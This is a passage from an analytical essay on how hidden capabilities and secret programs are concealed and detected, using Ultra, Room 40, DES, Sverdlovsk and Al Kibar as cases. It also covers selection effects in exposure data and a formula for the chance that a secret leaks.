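An owner can increase stealth by giving the enemy a false explanation for what the resource achieves. Britain did this with Ultra, the intelligence it obtained by breaking enemy ciphers in the Second World War, which stayed secret until the 1970s. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, described how. (Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.)

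In the Mediterranean, the British knew from decrypted messages which supply ships were sailing to North Africa. Before attacking a ship, they had to send an aeroplane or submarine to sight it, apparently by chance, and report it in a radio signal that the enemy could intercept. At some stages of the war the British sank 40 to 60% of the ships on the route. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aeroplanes there.

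The sinkings were a visible effect of the codebreaking. But with so many apparent submarines and aeroplanes about, such losses seemed almost as probable without codebreaking as with it, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. The trick also depended on an enemy able to intercept the sighting reports, which illustrates Axelrod's suggestion that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception.

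Ultra was harder to hide in the Atlantic, because the British first used it there to steer convoys away from German submarines. More submarines were at sea, but they were finding fewer convoys. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that 282,000 tons of shipping were sunk each month in the four months to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of that year. To explain the change, the British spread a rumour that they had radar that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. British pilots repeated it under German interrogation, and captured submariners passed it on in letters home.

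The Germans held an inquiry into whether the British were reading messages sent with Enigma, Germany's main cipher machine. Their cipher experts said this was impossible, so the inquiry blamed radar. The Italians also warned the Germans that Allied behaviour looked suspicious. The Germans might have settled the matter by sending an Enigma message about a convoy that didn't exist and watching whether a British aeroplane went to look for it.

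Sometimes the British did have to hold back. If they could not provide a cover story in time, they could not use the intelligence, according to Teaching History with 100 Objects' *Enigma cipher machine*. Britain used a cover story even with an ally, sending Moscow summaries of German plans and attributing them to senior German officers leaking through Switzerland.

British codebreakers had faced a similar problem in the First World War. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section, worked when secrecy about sources took priority over using the information, according to *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017). In January 1917 it intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. Showing it to the Americans might bring them in on Britain's side. But Reginald Hall, the director of naval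 intelligence, had to keep the Germans from learning that Britain had broken their codes, keep the Americans from learning that Britain was monitoring their diplomatic cable, and convince the Americans that the telegram was genuine, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*.

Hall waited, as the British hoped that Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February would bring America into the war. When President Wilson only broke off diplomatic relations, Hall decided to use the telegram, as *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram* recounts. By then he had a solution to all three problems. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, the German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City in a different code, and Hall got a copy of that version through a contact in the telegraph office there. The code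 was an older one that Britain was prepared to sacrifice, and Britain could now claim to have intercepted the telegram in Mexico.

This protected Room 40 during the war, but in the years that followed, British decrypts about German covert operations in neutral countries became public, along with a related lawsuit. *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), a paper from the US National Security Agency, blames this publicity for Germany's urgent efforts to improve its ciphers, which included a stronger version of Enigma. So whether a resource stays hidden also depends on how long its owner keeps quiet after using it.

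### Was Coventry sacrificed?

On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked the English city of Coventry and killed 507 civilians. According to a popular story, Winston Churchill knew the raid was coming and did nothing, because defending the city would have revealed that Britain was reading Enigma messages.

*Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* traces the idea that Churchill was warned to *The Ultra Secret*, a 1974 book that the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham wrote entirely from memory. According to him, a decrypt naming Coventry came in at about 3 p.m. on the day of the raid, and he immediately telephoned Churchill's office.

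The wartime records don't support this. According to an Air Ministry note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940*, officials knew the raid's code name and expected it around the full moon, with three alternative target areas. They also had a report that a German prisoner had told a room-mate that Coventry and Birmingham would be the targets. At 3 a.m. on 14 November, twelve hours before the supposed telephone call, the Air Staff issued orders to jam the Germans' radio beams, attack their airfields and concentrate night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders.

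Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, found that intelligence analysts doubted the prisoner's story and expected an attack on or near London. Churchill was leaving for the country that afternoon but turned back after receiving a secret message, because he did not want to be away while the capital was under attack. He spent the night on the Air Ministry roof, waiting for the bombers. When the German beams revealed the target, the Air Ministry sent fighters to patrol over Coventry and bombers to attack German airfields. In a piece published by the International Churchill Society (2009), Churchill's private secretary also argued that "no dilemma arose" because nobody knew the target until the Germans turned their beam on the city.

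Gilbert and the secretary both had ties to Churchill or a stake in his reputation, but the Air Staff's orders date from before the raid. Churchill's return to London would also make little sense if he knew the bombers were going to Coventry. Hinsley found no basis for claims that Ultra was of any value during the German bombing campaign. Coventry suffered because analysts doubted the one warning that named it, and because the defences failed.

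The story sounds plausible partly because sacrificing a city to protect Ultra could have been rational in Axelrod's model, but that is not evidence that anyone did it. Axelrod mentions the dispute in a footnote and cites historians on both sides.

### A trace that outsiders couldn't read

A finished product sometimes reveals hidden knowledge, but only to people who already know what to look for. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US national standard in 1977. It scrambles messages with eight lookup tables called S-boxes. The tables were public, but IBM would not explain how it had chosen them, and many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness in the cipher.

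Coppersmith, who had been on the DES design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew by 1974 about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and chose the cipher's tables to resist it.

An attacker using this method encrypts two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes each with a secret key, *k*, using an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the attacker compares the two mixtures, the key cancels out:

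(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing the key. If some input differences usually lead to particular output differences, the attacker can predict a pattern of differences through the cipher's 16 rounds and use it to work out parts of the key. Each input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and IBM required that no more than 8 of them lead to the same output difference. Each S-box the pattern passes through then cuts the attacker's chance of a correct prediction to at most a quarter of what it was.

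Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988 without knowing of IBM's work. Their attack on DES was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that they learned of IBM's earlier discovery only shortly before the book went to the publishers. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency, because explaining the tables in DES would have revealed the attack and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries.

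The evidence had been in public view since 1977. Outside researchers recovered several of IBM's design rules from the tables, but someone who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis could not tell what the rules protected against. IBM's reasons were a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, and many people guessed them wrong. AI firms that withhold findings could leave similar clues in their products.

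IBM left this trace because it used its knowledge to defend a public cipher. Someone who used the same technique to read other people's messages would have had no reason to publish anything.

### When inaction is informative

To judge what an actor's inaction means, it helps to ask what the actor would have lost by waiting.

Some actors gain nothing until they act. Thieves with stolen credit card numbers make no money by keeping them, and the numbers are worth about the same every week, so under Axelrod and Iliev's model they should start at once and continue as long as they can. If nobody has misused a batch of cards after six months, the thieves probably don't have working numbers. But a codebreaker learns something from every message without doing anything visible. A state that wants a secret weapon to deter its enemies is more like the thieves, because the weapon can't deter anyone who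 doesn't know about it.

The number of missed opportunities matters more than the number of quiet years. An actor that takes a quarter of its good opportunities has a 75% chance of ignoring any one of them, but only about a 6% chance of ignoring all of ten. An opportunity counts only if the actor's particular hidden resource would be useful in it. Axelrod notes that inside knowledge of tank operations is not worth much in a battle fought mainly in the air, however important the battle is.

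Inaction is also more informative if the advantage would soon disappear. The owners of a weapon like Stuxnet can't save it for long, because a software update might disable it. But IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis for at least 14 years before outsiders began to work it out, so a few years of silence about it meant very little.

Finally, restraint is less likely if several independent groups all have to show it. The patient owner described earlier has about a 40% chance of staying quiet for five years. The chance that five such owners all stay quiet is about 1%. Silence is therefore strong evidence against five such owners, but much weaker evidence against one. The 1% is too low if they are all waiting for the same crisis, because a calm period would keep all five quiet.

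Inaction is least informative when one disciplined organisation controls an advantage that will still be useful later. Ultra, the intelligence Britain got from breaking enemy codes in the Second World War, came close to this. Britain concentrated the work in one organisation, limited who could know about the results and had strict rules for using them, so the Germans could not have learned much by waiting for the British to do something careless.

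### Can patience explain everything?

Someone determined to believe in a hidden actor can use these ideas to explain any outcome. They can say that the stakes were high if the actor strikes, that it is waiting if it does nothing, and that any evidence pointing to somebody else is a cover story. Axelrod and Iliev's treatment of Chinese espionage shows how easy it is to find values of stealth and persistence that fit what an actor has already done.

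One way to prevent this is to choose the values first. Suppose an analyst suspects that a rival state can shut down the country's power grid. Before any crisis, the analyst could write down that the rival would probably use this ability in a war but not in a trade dispute. If a war comes and the grid keeps working, the analyst should become less confident that the rival has the ability. An analyst who decides only afterwards that the rival is saving it for a bigger war has changed the hypothesis, and should have given that version its own prior from the start.

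We should also give perfect patience its own prior, usually a small one. China seems to have used its control of rare earths too soon, the attack on Aramco contained mistakes that suggest haste, and Stuxnet's code escaped by accident. We can't infer from these examples how common discipline is, because there may be more disciplined actors whom nobody has caught. A perfectly patient actor, like the waiting network in Warren's case, is as quiet as no actor at all, so if its prior is 1%, no number of missed opportunities can bring the probability of a hidden actor below 1%. To go lower, we would need to look for things even a patient actor needs, such as staff, money and equipment, and fail to find them.

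## How long have large secret programs stayed hidden, and from whom?

Governments have kept programs with thousands of staff secret from the public for decades, but they have been much less successful at hiding them from rival intelligence services. The table compares eight programs. Each period starts roughly when the work began, and many of the figures are estimates.

| Program | People | Physical footprint | Hidden from the public | Hidden from rival services | What first exposed it |
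|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | About 130,000 at its peak | Three main sites, with new towns | 3 years | Soviet Union: hardly at all. Germany: throughout the war | Spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Bletchley Park, from 1939 | About 9,000 at its peak | A country estate and outstations | About 35 years | Soviet Union: about 3 years. Germany: throughout the war | A spy, then a memoir |
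| Soviet biological weapons, expanded from the mid-1970s | Perhaps 60,000 | Dozens of institutes, factories and test sites | About 5 years to the first reports, 17 to an admission | About 5 years to strong suspicion, 15 to an insider's account | An accident, then a defector |
| Natanz, Iran, from about 2000 | Unknown | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 years | At most about 2 years | An exile group |
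| Fordow, Iran, from about 2006 | Unknown | Tunnels for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3 years | Less than 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Al Kibar, Syria, from 2001 | Unknown | A reactor building and several linked sites | 6 years | About 6 years, with suspicions from 2003 | Stolen photographs |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, from 1970 | A handful | None | About 28 years | Unknown | GCHQ's own announcement |
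| US collection of phone records, from 2001 | Unknown | Computers and links to phone companies | About 5 years to the first reports, 12 to proof | Unknown | Press sources, then Snowden's documents |

### Who knew before the public did

The Manhattan Project built factories and towns at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Most workers knew only their own task. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Some details leaked. In March 1944, a Cleveland newspaper described a mysterious city in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, but the reporter could only guess its purpose.

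Soviet intelligence did far better. In 1941, its agents in Britain reported plans for a bomb, before the project formally existed and before Flerov noticed the missing physics papers. Spies inside the project later passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and having two sources reassured the Soviets that it wasn't American disinformation.

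The project's security officers missed both men. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, with the help of decrypted Soviet cables. The cables also pointed to Hall, but the US government did not charge him because a trial would have revealed that it could read Soviet messages. The public learned of his spying in 1995. Germany never discovered how far the Americans had got. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg, held by the British in August 1945, at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

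The staff of Bletchley Park worked in separate sections that knew little about each other, and nearly all of them kept quiet for three decades. They had signed the Official Secrets Act, most of them thought the secret was important, and hardly anyone outside knew enough to ask. Their silence shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for a long time, but one person was enough to betray it to a rival. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked there in 1942 and 1943, gave Moscow actual decrypts while the British government was sending Stalin disguised summaries.

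GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, kept a much smaller secret for 27 years. Ordinary ciphers require both sides to share a secret key in advance. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that, in principle, the receiver could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two strangers to agree on a key in 1974. American researchers published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ didn't announce its earlier discoveries until December 1997. Outsiders could rediscover the idea without learning that anyone else had it, and the work needed no building that a satellite might have photographed.

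Before 2013, many people suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Newspapers had reported wiretapping without warrants and a huge database of calls in 2005 and 2006. But in February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could only speculate that the government was intercepting their communications. That June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents that included a court order requiring a phone company to hand over its customers' call records every day.

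Outsiders found Iran's secret enrichment plants before they were finished. In August 2002 an exile opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. The group had the location right but thought the plant was for assembling reactor fuel. Analysts at a research institute in Washington then used commercial satellite images to work out that the plant was for enriching uranium, a process that can produce material for reactors or bombs. Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. It admitted to the site in September 2009, a few days before American, British and French leaders revealed it. US officials said they had been watching Fordow for years and thought Iran had confessed because it had found out that they knew.

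### Sverdlovsk: an accident and a cover story

In the spring of 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city 1,400 km east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it by touching infected animals, eating their meat or inhaling spores. Both superpowers had worked on turning the spores into a weapon, and the Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

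News of the Sverdlovsk outbreak took six months to reach the West. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the first report to a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which said a germ accident somewhere in Russia had killed thousands. That month, October 1979, the CIA was considering an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths linked to a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. Its analysts treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. They would have been surprised if the Soviets were working with a germ for which they had no effective antidote or vaccine.

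Early in 1980 the Frankfurt newspaper added that an explosion at a military site had released anthrax. US analysts then went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. These showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The analysts had held this evidence for most of a year without recognising what it might mean.

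By March the analysts were much more confident. In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, every agency except the State Department judged it highly probable that the Soviets still had an active biological weapons program at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

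The committee argued, among other things, that Soviet officials had said nothing about the outbreak, although they usually announced natural epidemics. Their silence was some evidence that something was unusual, because an announcement would have been normal. But it was weaker evidence of weapons than of embarrassment, because officials might also have kept quiet about a badly handled outbreak of food poisoning.

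The Soviet government then said that people had eaten tainted meat. This was a good cover story because anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. Anyone who believed it would expect sick cattle, sick people and a public health campaign, and all three had occurred.

The timing of the deaths was a weak point in the American explanation. They had continued for nearly two months, but experts believed that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about six days. The analysts therefore supposed that the early victims had inhaled spores and the later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the case. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the intelligence sources, which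 were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April also reported seeing nothing unusual.

The professor's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. The city had 1.2 million people, and most of the victims lived or worked in one narrow strip of its southern district. A foreigner elsewhere in the city could easily have missed the outbreak.

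In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and Meselson called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the tainted-meat explanation.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading institute, defected to Britain and contradicted the whole Soviet position. He described a huge research organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin documents to trace what Soviet officials did next. The Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk but backed down when the defence minister objected. In May 1990 the Politburo member in charge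 of military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective and misleading account of the program, so at least some of the deception was aimed at the country's own president. That August the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the words "We have no biological weapons".

Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the truth in 1992 as president of Russia. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said nobody had asked him. He also said that after the accident the head of the KGB had arranged for the Sverdlovsk production facilities to be scrapped, but that the military had moved the laboratories to another region.

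Yeltsin's admission wasn't proof, since he was blaming the previous regime, and the head of his own disarmament committee doubted it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) provided the proof. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers rebuilt them from a list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation, notes from 42 autopsies, names on gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

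Sixty of the 66 fell within a strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Farther south, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April.

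Tainted meat could not easily explain this pattern, because the cases would have depended on where people bought food, not on the wind direction on one particular day. The map also explained the late deaths. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, some victims took up to 43 days to fall ill, which fits old experiments on monkeys. So Meselson had been right to doubt the second wave of meat poisoning, but wrong to conclude that the intelligence agencies' main claim was doubtful too.

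Even this evidence did not establish what the staff at Compound 19 had been doing. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough to have come from research on defences against anthrax. US weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who also defected, said that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

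The case also shows that suspicious observers can underestimate a program. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s, which many scientists thought exaggerated, had understated the Soviet effort. After the accident the Soviets built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials learned its full extent only after Kazakhstan became independent and let them visit in 1995.

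### Al Kibar: a building with nothing to see

In April 2008, US intelligence officials told reporters how they had identified a secret nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert. According to the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they had evidence for years that something was going on but no clear indication of what it was.

Scientists from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, began visiting Syria in about 1997, but US analysts understood the significance of these contacts only after receiving new information in 2001. In 2002, North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. By 2003, the analysts judged from who was involved that the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was taking place. In 2005, they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the eastern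 region of Deir ez-Zor. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates.

The building's appearance revealed almost nothing. It had no obvious power supply, ventilation or cooling system. The Syrians had put it in a canyon and added thin walls and a false roof to disguise an outline that resembled the Yongbyon reactor. The only good older images showed the building with this disguise already in place.

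Weak clues like these can still add up. Suppose the visits, the equipment purchases, the tip about the region and the odd building were each three times as likely if Syria was building a reactor as if it wasn't. If the clues were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, which would raise a prior of 1% to 45%. But they weren't fully independent, because North Korea was also helping Syria with missiles, and a missile project could have explained the purchases, the shipments and the building. So the analysts needed evidence that a missile project could not explain.

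Israel supplied it. According to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission in March 2007 and copied files from his computer. The files included about three dozen colour photographs of the inside of the building, some showing North Korean workers. US officials later showed photographs of the steel-lined reactor vessel under construction and of a pattern of tubes like the one at Yongbyon.

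President Bush wanted to be sure the building was a reactor, because the intelligence failure over Iraq was still recent. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the photographs to those in the satellite images. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy also examined them. A CIA team assigned to challenge the conclusion reported that the building could only be a reactor or a fake reactor.

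The CIA also tested other explanations, as Michael Hayden, its director at the time, described in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). The analysts asked whether the building might be an ordinary power station or a water treatment plant, and listed the evidence against each idea. For example, a power station would have needed turbines and fuel storage, which were missing. They also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use.

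Hayden argued that the CIA would soon have identified the reactor without the photographs, because in the spring of 2007 the Syrians laid pipes to the river for a massive cooling system. That is easy to say afterwards, and Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who runs the blog, said he was inherently suspicious of such flattering accounts. Hayden may be right, but the pipes appeared very late. Once the Syrians finished the pipeline in early August, the reactor could start without any further work that a satellite could see.

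The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work. They had medium confidence, at the time, that North Korea was helping to build this reactor. They believed that Syria wanted it for weapons, because they could think of no other use for it. But they said their confidence in this was low, because they had found no work on a warhead and no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

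Because of these distinctions, Bush told the Israeli prime minister that the United States could not attack the reactor unless its intelligence agencies said the site was part of a weapons program. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007 without American help. The Syrians cleared the site, often at night or under tarpaulins, and blew up the remains in October, which briefly exposed the reinforced concrete around the reactor to satellites.

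The United States and Israel also kept their knowledge secret. Israeli officials expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him publicly. The US government told only 22 members of Congress. The public did not know about the reactor for months, but that was not evidence that its builders had hidden it from their enemies, because an intelligence service that finds a hidden program may have its own reasons to say nothing.

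Syria insisted that the site had been a conventional military base. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, judged it "very likely" to have been a reactor, according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2024 inspectors sampled three related locations and found particles of processed uranium at one. They settled the matter only after Assad fell late that year and the new government gave them wider access. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that their findings included cooling infrastructure that fits a nuclear reactor, a related site for making fuel, and about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a place Syria had never declared. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that 55 tons of the uranium had already been made into fuel rods.

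At the 2008 briefing, reporters asked where the fuel was and where Syria would have extracted the plutonium. The officials had no answer, and one admitted that the reactor made no sense without an extraction plant. The uranium existed all along. The IAEA now links one location to "planned reprocessing activities", so there may have been no finished extraction plant to find in 2007. The failure to find the uranium or a plant was weak evidence against a weapons program, as the officials seem to have realised.

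The purpose of Syria's reactor is still partly uncertain. In *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, Murphy (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the reactor was of a type that is very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

### What gives secret programs away

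People exposed more of these programs than machines did. Spies betrayed the Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park, a defector described Biopreparat, exiles named Natanz, and a contractor copied the NSA's files. The photographs in the Syrian case came from an official's home computer. All of these people had access to information that outsiders lacked, such as a building's purpose or the text of an order.

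Satellite images were most useful once somebody had said where to look. American analysts already had pictures of the roadblocks at Sverdlovsk, but didn't understand them until they heard a rumour. In Syria, a tip about the region led them to the building. Different sources can therefore be worth more together than separately, because an analyst can check a rumour against a photograph of a truck when either alone would be easy to dismiss or overlook.

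Foreign purchases and partners also risk exposing a program. North Korea's buyers and scientists were among the first signs of the Syrian project. Lewis wondered whether the Syrians might reasonably conclude afterwards that North Korean help had exposed the project while providing technology they could have obtained less conspicuously. A state that relies on its own engineers avoids this risk but will probably take longer.

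An accident can expose a secret program even when no enemy is looking for it. A missing filter at Sverdlovsk released anthrax, which can kill people kilometres away. Dozens died, and the authorities had to explain the deaths to doctors, relatives and eventually foreign governments. This risk depends on what the program handles, since a mistake in a GCHQ mathematician's notebook would have harmed nobody.

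In several cases, specialists suspected the truth long before anyone could prove it. US intelligence reached the right general conclusion about Sverdlovsk in 1980, and independent scientists confirmed it in 1994. Seven years passed between the first newspaper reports on the NSA's phone records and Snowden's documents. The IAEA took 19 years after the Israeli strike to settle what Syria had been building. During such gaps, "there is no proof" can be true even though well-informed people have good reasons for their suspicions. These cases don't show that most suspicions are right. The United States also accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators including Meselson eventually found the charge unsubstantiated.

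### The programs missing from the table

The table can include only programs that somebody exposed, so we can't conclude from the average period in it, about 13 years, how long large secrets last. This is a selection effect, like the one that hid the small fish from Eddington's fisherman.

Suppose that governments started 100 secret programs 50 years ago, and that each has had a 2% chance of exposure every year. On average, such a program would stay hidden for 50 years. By now about 64 of the 100 would have been exposed, after an average of 21 years. A historian who studied only those 64 would underestimate how long the average program stays secret by more than half. The error would be larger if some of the programs were so well protected that they had almost no chance of exposure.

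The same effect makes recent secrets look short-lived. In the table, the two longest-lasting secrets began in 1939 and 1970, while the programs that began after 2000 stayed secret for 2 to 12 years. A program that began in 2001 and stays hidden for 35 years cannot appear in any table until 2036, so we would see the same pattern even if secrets were as easy to keep as ever. Better satellites and the internet may also have contributed.

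An opposite bias makes secrets look longer-lasting than they are. Programs that rivals discovered within a few weeks, or that governments abandoned because they expected discovery, seldom become famous enough to include. Because unknown numbers of cases are missing at both ends, we can learn little from the average about how long a typical secret lasts.

A single case can still show what is possible. Bletchley Park, for example, shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades. But we can't use the table to estimate how often they succeed or how likely a program is to be detected, because it includes only programs that somebody eventually detected.

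A fairer test would use secrets that were exposed for reasons unrelated to how well they were hidden. When a government collapses, its successors may open archives and buildings that no foreign service had found, and researchers could then check how much outsiders had already known. In one small example, Syria's new government told the IAEA in July 2026 about the undeclared uranium store. Inspectors had never been there, but Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been closely monitoring a suspected storage facility for two years. At Stepnogorsk, by contrast, access revealed a much larger operation than outsiders had understood. This method still misses governments that never fell, which may be better at keeping secrets.

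### Are nuclear programs becoming easier to hide?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that those trying to detect secret bomb programs still have the advantage over states that want to build one, but could lose it. They have the advantage today, the paper argues, because nuclear material is hard to make discreetly. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium requires large facilities or produces emissions that instruments can pick up. Inspectors concentrate on the material because the last stage, turning it into a weapon, can take place in a small laboratory.

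Several technologies could make the earlier stages harder to notice. With 3D printing, a state might make centrifuge parts instead of ordering them from foreign suppliers who could report the sale. Computer simulations can replace some tests. Allison and Herzog worry most about AI models that could supply expertise a state would otherwise have to recruit, leaving fewer specialists for others to notice, bribe or persuade to defect. Companies have commercial reasons to improve such models quickly, whatever the effect on nuclear weapons.

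Detection is also improving. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, thermal sensors can detect heat from a reactor, and software can search trade records for suspicious purchases. But inspection agencies adopt new tools slowly, and often only after a shock, such as the 1991 discovery of a large Iraqi program that inspectors had mostly missed.

To explore this race, Allison and Herzog define a Relative Advantage Index:

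*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

*P* is how well a state can evade detection at time *t*, and *D* is how well the rest of the world can detect it. The simulations start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index (*P* − *D*) begins at −30. A negative value favours the detectors, and a positive one favours the hiding state. *P* follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly before it levels off, while *D* rises in occasional steps. If *P* doubled twice, to 80, while *D* rose one step, to 60, the index would climb to +20.

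The starting values are assumptions chosen to represent a consensus, and nobody can measure either quantity directly. Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thinking, not as a prediction. It mainly shows that the outcome depends on how fast concealment improves compared with detection, so better satellites alone don't determine it. They also note a counterargument from the political scientist Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new tools into their nuclear programs, as they did with complicated technology in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that most states will have people who can use it.

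The prior probability that secret programs exist and the probability of detecting them also affect each other through governments' choices. A state that expects to be caught may stay within the law and build civilian facilities that would shorten the path to a bomb later. If it thinks detection has become unreliable, it is more likely to start a secret program. A fall in the detection probability could therefore raise the prior probability, and analysts who see nothing would be less reassured than before because programs would be both harder to detect and more likely to exist.

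Syria's experience suggests that the stage of a program matters as much as the date. The reactor needed a large building, foreign help and a pipeline to a river, and rival intelligence services found it before it started operating. The uranium, which only had to be stored, stayed beyond the inspectors' reach until 2026. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it.

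## Can the chance that a secret leaks be calculated?

People often dismiss a theory about a large plot by saying that someone would have talked by now. To calculate the chance of a leak, we need to know how many people share the secret, how long they have to keep it, and how likely each of them is to leak it in a given year. The last number is the hardest to find, and estimates of it from real cases differ by a factor of about 300.

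### The formula

The best-known attempt is Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes assumed that everyone in a plot has the same small probability, *p*, of giving it away in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. He also assumed that one person's leak doesn't depend on anyone else's, and that a single leak would expose the plot. He left out discovery by outsiders.

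Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, derives the formula in simple steps. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − *p*, two people both keep it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *N* people all keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treated leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur at random but at a steady average rate. The probability *L* that the plot is exposed within *t* years is then

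*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

where e is about 2.718. Unless the group is very large, the result depends almost entirely on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A hundred people keeping a secret for 50 years run about the same risk as a thousand people keeping one for 5.

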